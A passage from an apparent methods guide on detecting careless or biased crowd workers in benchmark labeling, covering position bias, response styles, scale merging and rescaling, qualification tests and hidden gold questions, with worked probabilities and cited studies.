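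Suppose a worker judges the items in 70% of comparisons and, in the rest, ignores them and clicks left 90% of the time. Suppose also that the worker picks the better item in 80% of the real judgments. This worker clicks left 83% of the time when the better item is on the left and 41% of the time when it is on the right. A left click is only about twice as likely when the left item is better, while a right click is about 3.5 times as likely when the right item is better, so a right click gives the model more information about which item is better.

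Bugakova and colleagues report that factorBT ranked items more accurately than earlier models on real crowdsourced data. With factorBT, benchmark builders also don't have to decide whether to exclude a worker with a partial bias.

### Showing a pair twice

A builder can also test for position bias directly, by showing a worker the same pair again later with the sides swapped. A worker with a firm preference will pick the same item and so click the other side. The table shows what to expect from four kinds of worker if the items are placed at random the first time.

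| Worker | Same item both times | Left both times | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks left | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Picks the better item 80% of the time | 68% | 16% | 16% |
| Certain about half the pairs, clicks left on the rest | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The second and fourth workers are equally consistent, but the fourth provides much better labels. Builders should therefore check both how often a worker's choices disagreed and which side the worker clicked when they did.

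Swapping the sides when a pair is repeated is essential, because otherwise someone who always clicks left will agree with themselves every time and look like the most reliable worker. This matters for any scheme that rewards consistency, such as the "self-consistency monitoring" in *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which assesses annotators by having them label the same pair twice.

Several studies of language models have shown human raters the same pairs in both orders. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), people judged 15 pairs of responses and the same 15 in reverse order, which gave each person a score for order bias. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two responses were, then repeated some pairs in reverse order after a delay. It also included pairs of identical responses, and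 annotators gave the highest similarity rating in 31 of 32 cases. If workers were instead asked which response is better, identical pairs would show which side they click when the responses don't differ.

Honest raters change their minds too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. That happens to be the same rate as for the worker in the table who picks the better item 80% of the time. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues link sensitivity to presentation order with satisficing, but they also note that people often form a weak preference on the spot. A worker who switches on a close pair may have no firm opinion about it.

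Ten swapped pairs are enough to detect someone who always clicks left, because that person switches items on all ten, which a rater with 68% consistency would almost never do. They are much less useful for detecting random clicking. A random clicker would pick the same item on at least seven of the ten pairs 17% of the time, and 40% of the time the honest rater would do so on fewer than seven.

Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, encountered this problem with four mathematicians who judged which of two proofs took the less standard route. Twelve of the pairs appeared three times each. Three mathematicians chose the same proof every time for 11, 11 and 9 of these pairs, but the fourth did so for only 4. Someone clicking at random would do so for 4 or more pairs about 35% of the time.

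Somani notes that the check couldn't distinguish random clicking from a fixed position bias. If the sides are drawn at random each time, a person who always clicks left will, like a random clicker, choose the same proof three times for about a quarter of the 12 pairs, or 3. Deliberately swapping the sides at least once for each pair would have reduced that person's score to zero. Counting left clicks over all 100 comparisons would also have distinguished the bias from random clicking.

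Somani excluded the fourth rater based on both the consistency check and speed. The rater spent a median of about seven seconds on comparisons designed to need 90 to 120 seconds of reading. Somani chose the consistency check after seeing the responses, so it is weaker evidence than a rule fixed in advance.

Builders should spread repeated pairs throughout a job and keep using them in later jobs. *Crowdsourcing preference tests, and how to detect cheating* (Buchholz and Latorre, 2011) drew on 127 crowdsourced tests of synthetic speech and found that at least one type of cheating became more common over time if nobody checked for it.

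## Are workers who favour extreme or middle options careless?

A strong preference for the ends or the middle of a rating scale is weak evidence of carelessness, because it may just be the worker's response style. A benchmark builder can learn more by checking whether the worker's answers still depend on what each item says.

### Three habits and how to count them

Psychologists distinguish several response styles. Someone with an extreme style prefers the highest and lowest options, and someone with a middle style prefers the center. Someone with an agreeing style, also called acquiescence, tends to agree with whatever the question states. Each style is usually measured as the share of a person's answers that fit it. In an example from CRAN's guide to resquin, a person who answers 1, 2 and 5 on three five-point questions has an extreme share of 67%, a middle share of 0% and an agreeing share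 of 33%.

Like straight-lining, these shares mean little if all the questions are about the same thing. One of the three studies in *Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) therefore used 39 questions with no common subject. A varied set of benchmark items serves the same purpose.

A four-point scale has no midpoint, but a benchmark builder can count the two inner options. In the table from Yang and colleagues, Worker 3 chose one of these for 98% of answers, which looks like a strong preference for the middle.

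Worker 1 is harder to classify. This worker chose A or D for 67% of answers, but almost all of those were A. If the tallies pool all four questions, Worker 1 could have chosen D for 3,633 answers and did so 31 times. The final labels were on the "no" side for about 40% of items on the three questions that offered D, so someone who simply preferred firm answers should have chosen it far more often. The tally fits an agreeing style, or inattention, better than an extreme style.

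### How stable the habits are

Response styles last for years. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (2016) used randomly drawn sets of questions from a German panel survey. Lasting differences between people explained, on average, 49% to 59% of the variation in extreme and agreeing styles at any one time. Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, gave the same people two questionnaires a year apart with no questions in common. They also found an important stable component, so the habit does not depend on particular questions.

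Differences in how much people favour the ends of a scale are also very common. In *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,457 datasets from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-old students. Each dataset held one country's answers to one set of four-option questions in one year. The researchers compared a model in which students differed only in the attitude being measured with six models in which they also differed in this preference. The simpler model did not fit best in any of the datasets.

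Given this evidence, a personal habit could plausibly explain a lopsided tally, but the evidence doesn't rule out carelessness. Laziness can also be a lasting trait, and PISA students have little to lose by answering its attitude questions carelessly.

Styles also seem to vary with culture. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), people gave 36 ratings each on a five-point scale. The ends of the scale made up 26% of ratings in Japan and 48% in both Argentina and Italy. This difference partly reflects lower ratings in Argentina and Italy, where the average was about 2.0, compared with 2.7 in Japan. Many of the extra extreme ratings were probably 1s from people who thought the music fitted poorly. Each person's ratings also varied less in Argentina and Italy than in Japan, whereas one would expect them to vary more if people there were using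 both ends of the scale more.

A worker's background is a poor predictor of their response style. Within each country in the music study, the share of extreme answers per person had a standard deviation of about 19 or 20 percentage points, almost as large as the gap between countries. Henninger and Plieninger report in their review of earlier research that more educated people seem to answer less extremely, while findings on age and gender conflict. Weijters and colleagues found that demographic characteristics explained only a small part of the stable component of response style.

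The task can change how people use a scale. According to the same review, offering fewer options led people to choose extreme answers more often, and putting them under mental strain made them more likely to agree. Extreme answers can also reflect skill. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* reports that more able people chose the ends of the scale more often because they recognized which responses were clearly right or wrong.

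### Habit or refusal to judge?

A worker who nearly always chooses "neutral" may be avoiding effort, or may have a strict standard for choosing anything stronger. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) includes a profile, written by a language model, of an annotator who often chose "neutral" when the context suggested a stronger answer. According to the profile, the annotator kept to the literal meaning and avoided inferences that the text might not support. The annotator's written explanations reveal this consistent way of judging. Most benchmark workers only click an option, so builders need other evidence of how those workers judge.

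The best test for carelessness is whether the worker's answers rise and fall with the items. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures of this for people who rate harmfulness. Both need the items to be sorted into harmful and harmless, either by trained experts or by the rest of the crowd.

One measure, weighted recall area, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item gets a higher score from the worker than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as failures:

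separation = Σ P(score = s | harmful) × P(score < s | harmless)

The other measure, monotonic precision area, tests whether items are more likely to be harmful at each step up the scale. For each score, the builder calculates what share of the items with that score are harmful. The measure rewards increases in this share from lower to higher scores and penalizes decreases. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the lower half of the scale contains only harmless items and the upper half only harmful ones.

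The table applies both measures to five invented workers who use a scale from 0 to 3. Half of the items are harmful.

| Worker | Separation | Ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, uses all four scores equally | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accurate, uses only 0 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Accurate, uses only 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Always gives 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 0.38 | 0 |

Separation clearly distinguishes accurate workers from careless ones, whichever part of the scale they use. The ordering measure gives low scores to accurate workers who use only two options, because their answers can't express finer differences. Their labels are less informative as a result, but the low scores are not a sign of inattention.

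Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern in ratings of AI-generated images. When compared with expert labels, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest ordering scores but separated harmful from harmless images about as well as other groups. Groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the experts. Someone who disagrees with the crowd may be seeing harms that others miss, and the researchers warn against using the measures to exclude groups.

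Pairs of items with a known order offer a similar test. Ghafouri and colleagues had people rate the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale. If someone rated the more harmful prompt in a pair more than 15 points below the less harmful one, the researchers took this as a sign that the person was not engaging with the content. But a worker who gives every prompt a 50 will never make that mistake. To catch this worker, a builder also has to check that the more harmful prompt usually gets the higher score, even if only by a few points.

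Response time also helps, if the builder knows how response style affects it. Henninger and Plieninger timed 161, 154 and 786 people in their three online studies. People with an extreme style were not rushing. When a person's tendency to give extreme answers was 30 percentage points higher, response times were 22%, 15% and 8% longer in the three studies. The delay was mainly on answers that weren't extreme. According to the combined effects in the researchers' model, an extreme answer from such a person took about 14% longer in the first study, 2% longer in the second and 5% less time in the third.

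In the two studies that offered a midpoint, people took about 20% longer to choose it than to choose a side, which suggests that they often weighed both sides first. People with a strong tendency to choose middle options chose the midpoint faster than others did, but were neither faster nor slower overall.

These results mostly describe attentive people, because the researchers had already removed 26 participants from the first study and 44 from the second after validity checks. We therefore can't tell from them how many extreme or middle answers in an unscreened crowd are careless. They do suggest comparing each worker's response times across different answers. Someone who habitually gives extreme answers should slow down before choosing "maybe", whereas someone who occasionally clicks a different button to avoid detection has no reason to slow down.

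Gold questions can settle many of the remaining cases if some have an obvious "yes" answer and others an obvious "no". In Yang and colleagues' example of the outdoor shopper and the formal suit, the answer is a firm "no". A cautious worker might answer "maybe no", which is on the correct side, while "maybe yes" suggests that the worker hasn't read the question. If Worker 3 had chosen between B and C at the usual rates without reading, the chance of getting the correct side on all ten of five obvious "yes" and five obvious "no" questions would have been about 0.03%. Builders should therefore grade the side separately from the strength, so that they don't fail careful workers for giving cautious answers.

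### Merging four options into two

Yang and colleagues dealt with response styles on the first three questions by counting A and B as "yes" and C and D as "no". They explain that some annotators consistently favored extreme answers while others tended toward intermediate ones, and that they wanted labels that resembled a practical decision to accept or reject something.

Suppose Dana always chooses the extreme options, Eli always chooses the middle ones, and Yuri always says "yes" but varies how firmly.

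| Item | Dana | Eli | Yuri | Dana, merged | Eli, merged | Yuri, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | A | B | B | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | B | A | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | D | C | B | no | no | yes |
| 5 | D | C | A | no | no | yes |
| 6 | D | C | A | no | no | yes |

Dana and Eli never choose the same option, but they take the same side on every item, so their answers are identical after merging. Yuri still says "yes" to everything, and he now agrees with each of them on exactly half of the items. Merging removes differences in strength but not a preference for one side, so builders still have to detect workers like Yuri.

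Yang and colleagues used both merging and exclusion. They excluded Worker 3, among others, even though merging is meant to account for exactly this worker's habit of choosing the middle options.

Merging discards information from workers who use the whole scale. Three A answers produce the same final label as three B answers, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes a product the customer would certainly buy from one they might buy. Merging also exaggerates small differences. Two unsure workers who choose B and C, which are neighbors on the scale, now count as disagreeing completely, even though workers who choose A and B count as agreeing.

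The loss is more serious in the fourth question, which asked whether to keep showing the customer similar products. Yang and colleagues merged answers B and C into a single "no", though B meant products with different features in the same category and C meant products in a different category. These are different recommendations rather than weaker and stronger versions of the same one.

Merging answer options also raises agreement automatically. Three people clicking at random all choose the same answer about 6% of the time with four options and 25% of the time with two. A benchmark builder who reports higher agreement after merging should therefore correct for chance.

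### Rescaling each worker's answers

A builder who wants to keep the strength of answers can standardize them by subtracting the worker's average from each answer and dividing by the worker's standard deviation. With A = 4 and D = 1, Dana's and Eli's answers all become 0.91 or −0.91. This removes the difference between their styles, while a worker who used all four options would still have four distinct values.

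Standardizing handles Yuri badly. His average is 3.67 and his standard deviation is 0.52, so his As become 0.65 and his Bs −1.29. His meaningless "maybe yes" counts as a stronger "no" than Dana's firm "no". The method also fails for someone who always gives the same answer, because it would divide by a standard deviation of zero. Builders should remove careless workers before standardizing.

Subtracting an average also assumes that everyone saw similar items and would have judged them similarly overall. In the music study, standardizing removes Japan's higher overall level but keeps each country's pattern of high and low ratings. If Japanese listeners really found a better fit between the music and the tastes, standardizing removes that difference too.

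Some researchers estimate how high each annotator's ratings usually are as part of a larger model. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) did this in *Who and What?*, a study of ratings of harmful language, by giving each annotator a separate intercept. With the intercepts included, none of the annotators' characteristics, such as age or gender, had a clear effect by itself in two of the datasets. An earlier study of one of those datasets had found such effects, and Maurer and colleagues think the intercepts may explain the difference.

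An intercept shifts all of a person's ratings up or down by the same amount, so it can't represent a tendency to choose extreme or middle options. It also can't represent an effect found in the same dataset of offensiveness ratings of Reddit comments, where hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings.

### Giving each worker separate thresholds

Item response theory, a family of models that relate people's answers to properties of the people and the questions, can represent these styles. Psychologists normally use it to measure a person's trait, but for a benchmark the goal is to measure the item's position, θ, such as how well a product fits a customer's intention. A threshold is the position at which two neighboring options are equally likely.

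Number the options from 0 for D to 3 for A. In one version of the model, the probability of option k is proportional to:

exp(kθ + sₖη + dₖ)

The dₖ set the usual thresholds. η is the worker's extreme style, and sₖ is 1 for the two end options and 0 for the others. A positive η therefore makes both ends more likely, and a negative η makes both less likely. Suppose the usual thresholds are −1, 0 and 1, and an item has a position of 0.8:

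| Worker | Threshold between B and A | D | C | B | A | "Yes" side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle habit (η = −1) | 2 | 2% | 25% | 56% | 17% | 73% |
| No particular habit (η = 0) | 1 | 3% | 19% | 43% | 35% | 78% |
| Extreme habit (η = 1) | 0 | 5% | 12% | 26% | 57% | 83% |

All three workers see the item in the same way, but the most likely answer is A for one and B for the other two. A model that has estimated η can allow for this by treating an A from the worker with the extreme habit as weaker evidence of a very good fit. Merging works fairly well for habits like these because the three workers' chances of answering on the "yes" side differ by only ten points, as the last column shows.

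Adjusting for extreme response style can considerably increase the share of variance explained. Schoenmakers and colleagues cite a study in which that share was 69.5% with the adjustment and 53.5% without it. That result comes from questionnaires, however, and benchmark workers may not give enough answers to estimate their thresholds well.

The models don't replace a check for carelessness. In their tutorial *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026) treat careless responding as a separate problem, which varies more with the stakes and the mental burden of the task. They screened for attention before fitting their models to 477 people's answers. Mishra and colleagues object that these models usually place everyone's judgments on a common scale, so they can treat a real difference in what people consider harmful as error.

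### Changing the scale or explaining it

Builders can also try to prevent the problem by removing the midpoint from the scale, which forces workers to choose a side. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, a review of measurement methods, reports that scales with four or six points reduce extreme, middle and agreeing response styles compared with scales that have a midpoint.

Scales without a midpoint clearly don't eliminate extreme or middle styles. Schoenmakers and colleagues found differences in extreme style in four-option questions almost everywhere they looked, and Worker 3 kept to the middle of a scale with no midpoint. Forcing a choice is also a problem when an item is balanced, because a careful worker then has to pick a side more or less arbitrarily. If balanced items are common, it is better to keep a neutral option and test separately whether workers who use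 it are reading the items.

Another approach is to attach an example to each point on the scale, so that workers agree on what "maybe yes" means. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) gives detailed examples. Its lowest satisfaction rating is for a customer who was angry throughout and regrets using the product, and its highest is for one who found everything quick and easy. That work concerns survey answers generated by language models, so it isn't evidence that such examples change how people use a scale. A benchmark builder could test this by giving the examples to a random half of the workers and comparing how the two halves rate the same items.

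## What do qualification tests and hidden test questions keep out?

A qualification test keeps out people who can't do the task or don't try even when they know they're being checked. It reliably keeps out one-sided workers only if its answers are balanced enough that giving the same one every time fails. It does little to stop people who answer carefully during the test and stop reading the questions afterwards, so many benchmark builders also hide gold questions, which have known answers, in the real work.

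### From 300 candidates to 11

Yang and colleagues invited only people with more than 2,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk and an approval rate above 90%. Candidates took a qualification test based on real shopping sessions, with answers the researchers had checked, and had to complete at least 20 questions and score above 75% to pass. The researchers then removed workers who were obviously making little effort, especially those who almost always chose the same side of the scale. A second screening round found several more. Of 300 candidates, 11 (3.7%) remained for the main job.

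The approval rate is a weak filter because it shows only whether earlier customers accepted the work, and a customer who never checks for one-sided answers will approve them. The 90% cutoff is also lenient, since someone with 2,000 approved tasks could have had about 220 rejected. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, required crowd workers to have a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and an approval rate of at least 98%, which would allow about 40 rejections for the same 2,000 approved tasks. But a stricter cutoff helps only if the earlier customers checked the answers.

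The nine one-sided workers whose tallies Yang and colleagues published seem to have passed the test. If the researchers removed nobody else at that stage, 20 people had passed, and the researchers judged nearly half of them to be one-sided. The test may have had too few questions whose answer was "no". It is also possible that these workers made an effort only while they were being tested, or that they were careful people whose lean was too slight to show up in 20 questions.

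### The odds of passing

Suppose a test has 20 yes/no gold questions. A score above 75% then means at least 16 correct answers. If a worker has the same chance, a, of getting each question right, the probability of passing is:

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) × aᵏ × (1 − a)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 16 to 20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions the worker gets right. A worker who flips a coin has a = 0.5 and passes 0.6% of the time.

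Whether a worker who always says "yes" can pass depends on how the builder picked the questions. If ten answers are "yes" and ten are "no", this worker always scores 10 and fails. But the builder might draw the questions at random from a pool like the one for Yang and colleagues' third question, where 71.8% of the final labels were positive. The worker then passes if at least 16 of the 20 answers are "yes", which happens about 30% of the time.

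The table also includes the generous worker from the discussion of sensitivity and specificity, who labels 95% of "yes" items and 60% of "no" items correctly.

| Worker | Passes with 10 "yes" and 10 "no" questions | Passes with questions from a 71.8% "yes" pool |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Always says "yes" | 0% | 30% |
| Careful, generous | 51% | 83% |
| Right 80% of the time on both answers | 63% | 63% |
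| Right 90% of the time on both answers | 96% | 96% |

The test rejects more than a third of the workers who are right 80% of the time, though their labels would be accurate enough for a majority vote. In a crowd of 270 of these careful workers and 30 who always answer "yes" without reading the question, a test drawn from the lopsided pool would reject about 100 of the 270 and admit about nine of the 30.

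Raising the pass mark to 18 correct answers is a poor way to keep those nine out. The always-yes worker still passes the lopsided test 5% of the time, while a worker who is right 80% of the time now passes only 21% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time only 68%. Balancing the yes and no questions keeps out every always-yes worker without lowering the pass rate of workers who are equally accurate on both. The test can be balanced even if the dataset isn't, because its purpose is to measure the worker.

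Balancing makes the test harder for the generous worker to pass, even though a statistical model could make good use of that worker's labels. Instead of setting one overall pass mark, a builder who plans to fit such a model might check for any real difference between how often the worker answers "yes" when the correct answer is "yes" and how often when it is "no".

A longer test also helps, though it means twice as much testing. With 40 balanced questions and a pass mark of 28, a coin-flipper passes 0.8% of the time, nearly as rarely as before, while a worker who is right 80% of the time passes 96% of the time.

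When balancing is impractical, a builder can correct the score for chance. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, did this for a dataset of about 200,000 Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, which annotators labeled as positive, neutral or negative. Candidates needed a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers that match, and pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each side uses each label. In the finished dataset, 47.6% of the comments are negative. Someone who answered "negative" to every comment in a test with that mix would match 47.6% of the answers, but pₑ would also be 47.6%, so kappa would be 0. Giving the same answer every time also yields a kappa of 0 on any other mix with at least two labels.

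However, a few mistakes can lower kappa sharply on a short test where most of the answers are the same. If only four of 20 answers are "no", a worker who gets two of those wrong and every other question right is 90% accurate but has a kappa of 0.62, and would fail.

Imbalance alone probably doesn't explain how the nine workers in Yang and colleagues' table passed the test. If the test had equal numbers of the four kinds of question and the same mix of answers as the finished benchmark, someone who always gave the positive answer would pass only 1% to 2% of the time. It seems more likely that the nine tried harder during the test than after it, or that some were careful people who leaned toward one answer.

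### Trial rounds

A trial round uses ordinary items under ordinary conditions, so it can show how people work when they no longer feel they are being tested. It also yields enough answers to measure how strongly each worker favors one answer. The nine excluded workers together gave exactly 24,000 answers. Three workers would give that many if each completed the same 2,000 questionnaires, so an entire round of labeling may have gone to waste. The benchmark needed about 108,000 answers. Checking the tallies after each worker's first few hundred answers would have been much cheaper.

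Hazra and colleagues used their trial round partly for teaching. Annotators had to decide whether a conversation between a student and a tutor showed a particular risk, such as a student trying to get the answer without thinking. The crowd workers read the guidelines, studied three worked examples for each type of risk (one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline) and labeled 15 trial items. They could then discuss disagreements with a moderator in a shared document. To start the main task, they had to agree with at least 80% of the known answers in the trial and score at least eight out of ten on a separate quiz.

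Requiring workers to pass two tests can exclude many careful people. A worker who is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions has a 68% chance of getting at least eight of ten right and a 65% chance of getting at least 12 of 15, but a 44% chance of doing both. In practice, all 24 crowd workers who passed the quiz took part in the main task, so the trial round doesn't seem to have excluded anyone. It may have been more useful for clearing up misunderstandings, which can't be distinguished from carelessness by a pass mark alone.

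### Hidden questions during the work

Hidden gold questions can catch people who stop making an effort after they pass a qualification test. In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) collected ten judgments on each of about 30,000 arguments. They used the same question about quality as Toledo and colleagues, and the same kind of hidden test question about which side an argument takes. A test question came before a fifth of the arguments, and the researchers removed anyone who failed more than 20% of these questions, along with all their judgments. They typically removed 5% to 10% of the contributors to each part of the job.

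These contributors came from a pool of 600 workers the researchers had chosen, whose answers had agreed well with other people's in earlier tasks. A good record evidently doesn't guarantee that someone will pass the next set of checks, though some of those removed may have been unlucky. A worker who is right 90% of the time has a 7% chance of getting at least three of ten test questions wrong.

Contributors wrote one argument for and one against each topic, so the two sides were balanced. If the test questions had the same mix, someone who always answered "for" would miss about half of them and would have a 95% chance of missing at least three of the first ten. If the questions came from a pool where 71.8% of the answers were "yes", someone who always answered "yes" would have only a 57% chance of missing that many. As in Toledo and colleagues' study, though, someone could pass these questions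 and still recommend every argument.

The more often hidden questions appear, the less bad work an annotator can submit before being caught. At the rate Gretz and colleagues used, an annotator sees ten test questions in about 50 items. Alim and colleagues made 2% of the items gold checks, so ten checks took about 500 comments. Their 14 annotators each labeled roughly 28,500 comments, including about 570 checks. That is plenty to judge each annotator at the end, but someone could stop reading for an afternoon and see only a few checks.

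A long good record can also hide a sudden decline. Suppose a worker has missed ten of the first 100 gold questions and then starts answering "yes" to everything, missing half of a balanced set. The overall failure rate doesn't rise above 20% until the worker has answered another 34 gold questions. With one gold question for every five items, that is about 170 careless labels. If only 2% of items are gold questions, it is about 1,700. Calculating the failure rate over the most recent 20 or 30 gold questions would reveal the change sooner.

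More frequent checks cost more, because builders pay for answers they already know. Builders also need many gold questions, because workers who see the same ones repeatedly may learn to recognize them.

Attention checks, which tell people which option to select, are easier to write because the builder doesn't need to know the correct answer to a real item. They also prove less, because someone can follow the instruction and still not do the task, and a one-sided worker passes without reading if the instruction names the favored option. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which asked people to score the quality of explanations, excluded anyone who failed more than one attention check. It had a separate rule for people who gave every explanation the same score, usually a 3, on the grounds that they were "not able (or did not bother)" to tell the explanations apart. It also removed two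 participants who never flagged a relevance score as incorrect.

### Asking for reasons

Some builders ask workers to justify their answers in writing. This slows down careless answering and shows whether the worker understood the item. The team that removed more than 350 annotators from its dataset of preferences between AI responses also had people review annotators' written explanations.

Requiring a written reason for only some answers can push annotators toward the others. Hazra and colleagues' interface required their undergraduate and doctoral annotators to explain "Invalid", "Misaligned" and "Borderline" labels, but not "Valid" or "Aligned". The reasons are useful for repairing bad items, but a tired annotator can avoid writing by approving everything. After the researchers had settled disagreements, 93% of the undergraduates' labels were "Valid" and 87% of the doctoral students'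 were "Aligned". Most of the items may well have deserved these labels, since the researchers had already filtered them. But the form also gave annotators an incentive to choose them, and it is impossible to tell from the results how much this affected their answers. Asking instead for a reason on a random tenth of the items, whatever the answer, would remove that incentive.

Written reasons are also weaker evidence than they used to be, because a worker can get a plausible one from a chatbot in seconds.

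### How many workers pass

Qualification standards vary widely among recent benchmarks, and *RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of videos for testing whether AI models can foresee accidents, fires and violence, has one of the strictest. To qualify, Mechanical Turk workers labeled 50 videos that the researchers had already labeled. They needed more than 98% agreement with the researchers on whether each video showed a risk, which, read literally, required a perfect score, since 49 out of 50 is exactly 98%. They also needed more than 90% agreement on the timing and description of the warning signs.

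A worker who is right 99% of the time has a 61% chance of getting all 50 yes/no labels right, and one who is right 95% of the time has an 8% chance. Requiring a perfect score makes sense only if the answers are obvious. They may have been, since two undergraduates with three hours of training matched the researchers' risk labels on all 20 videos in an earlier check. But the three researchers who wrote the guidelines had reached only 96% consensus on the 60 videos from which the test was drawn. Unless they left out the videos they still disagreed on, they held workers to a higher standard than they had met themselves.

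For *QA-Align* (2021), a dataset that matches pieces of information between related sentences, the researchers ranked workers instead of setting a passing score. They published what they called a "trap" task to find workers who did adequately, then chose six of the best.

| Project | Main hurdle | Workers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Over 75% on at least 20 questions, then removal of one-sided workers | 11 of 300 |
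| Hazra and colleagues (crowd workers) | At least 8 of 10 | 24 of 33 |
| Luo and colleagues | Over 98% on 50 yes/no labels | 7 |
| Alim and colleagues | Kappa of at least 0.65 | 14 of 14 |
| *QA-Align* | Best performers on a trial task | 6 |

The share of workers who pass depends as much on who applied as on how hard the test was. Alim and colleagues' annotators were undergraduates who spoke Bangla as their first language, knew the events and had trained on a pilot. Their kappas ranged from 0.66 to 0.81, so the test excluded nobody. Hazra and colleagues had already limited their crowd to science graduates with excellent approval rates. They ended up with eight workers in each of three subjects, so they probably kept recruiting until they had enough.

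Yang and colleagues' retention rate of 3.7% is very low even for an open marketplace. If all 300 candidates had been right 80% of the time, about 190 would have passed a 20-question test. Some of the missing workers presumably failed, while others may have lost interest or never finished the test. Without separate counts of those who failed and those who dropped out, the low rate isn't evidence that the other 96% were careless.

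### Does a test make the labels better?

The clearest way to find out what a qualification test keeps out is to have workers who passed and workers who failed label the same items, then compare both groups' labels with experts' labels. A benchmark builder could do this cheaply by letting a random sample of the workers who failed label a few hundred items. The comparison would also show how many good workers the test had rejected.

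A rougher comparison can be made between the study by Gretz and colleagues and the earlier one by Toledo and colleagues. Both used the same questions and the same kinds of check, but Gretz and colleagues gave the work only to their pool of 600 proven workers. Average agreement on which side an argument took rose from a kappa of 0.69 to 0.83. Agreement on whether the argument was good enough to recommend rose only from 0.10 to 0.12.

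The selected pool may have read more carefully, which would explain why the gain was on the question that has a correct answer. But the arguments also differed, as more of the earlier ones came from groups such as debate clubs, and the side they took may have been harder to identify. The researchers had also chosen these workers for agreeing with other people. That selection would itself produce some of the higher agreement, so the increase doesn't prove that the labels were more accurate.

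Hazra and colleagues' results suggest that screened crowd workers can come fairly close to experts. On nearly the same task, the doctoral students had an agreement score of 0.74 and the crowd workers 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But the study had no unscreened crowd for comparison, so the degree requirement or the training may have contributed more than the quiz.

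A qualification test that reliably found the better workers could cut the number of labels by two-thirds, because one worker who is right 90% of the time is about as accurate as a majority vote of three who are each right 80% of the time. QA-Align used one worker for each sentence pair in its training data, at 30 cents per pair, and two workers plus an arbitrator for its test data, at 82 cents. The risk of collecting only one label per item is that nobody can outvote a worker who stops reading.

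### What the tests cost

Strict selection leaves very few workers to do all the work. Yang and colleagues' benchmark has about 9,000 questionnaires, and each needed three workers. If the 11 workers shared the job equally, each filled in about 2,450 questionnaires and gave nearly 10,000 answers. One worker's bias toward a particular answer would then affect 27% of the items, compared with 3% in a pool of 100 workers. A larger pool would probably include more biased workers, but they would not all favor the same answer, and no single mistake in selection would matter much.

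The tests also select people who agree with the researchers, because the researchers decide which answers are correct. This is mostly harmless for questions of fact. It is harder to defend when the question is whether an imaginary shopper would buy something, since careful people can reasonably disagree with the researchers, and a test can then exclude people for minority opinions as well as for mistakes.

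The votes that Yang and colleagues published show roughly how much disagreement is normal in their task. All three workers took the same side on 57% of items for the first question, 35% for the second, 62% for the third and 72% for the fourth. If each worker gives the correct answer with probability a, and they make mistakes independently, all three agree with probability a³ + (1 − a)³. Solving for a gives accuracies of about 83%, 68%, 85% and 90%. A worker with these accuracies who answered five questions of each kind would pass the 20-question test only about two-thirds of the time. The real test was probably easier, because researchers tend to choose gold questions with clear answers, but such a test doesn't show how a worker will handle unclear items.

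Testing also takes up workers' time. If all 300 of Yang and colleagues' candidates finished the test, they gave at least 6,000 answers, or about 545 for each worker who was eventually kept. Hazra and colleagues' undergraduates needed about 2.5 minutes for a single exchange and six for a longer conversation, so at their pace a ten-item quiz takes between 25 minutes and an hour. If the test is unpaid, workers give that time for free, including the careful ones who fail by bad luck. An unpaid test may also put off good workers who can find paid work elsewhere. The QA-Align team paid workers for their training. Paying for every attempt encourages people to click through the test for the money, but the builder can limit each person to one attempt.

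Finally, passing a qualification test becomes weaker evidence of careful work as the job goes on. A test on the first day could not have predicted that the three sentiment annotators would give longer and longer runs of identical labels. Gretz and colleagues discarded everything that failing workers had done in the task. This is simple, but it also throws away the labels of someone who worked carefully for weeks before slipping. Alim and colleagues instead paused annotators whose agreement on the gold checks fell too low, retrained them on the kinds of comment they had misjudged and made them requalify. They then reviewed the affected batches and relabeled them where necessary. That takes more supervision, but it keeps the good work and lets a tired annotator return to the task.

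## How accurately do automatic filters find careless workers?

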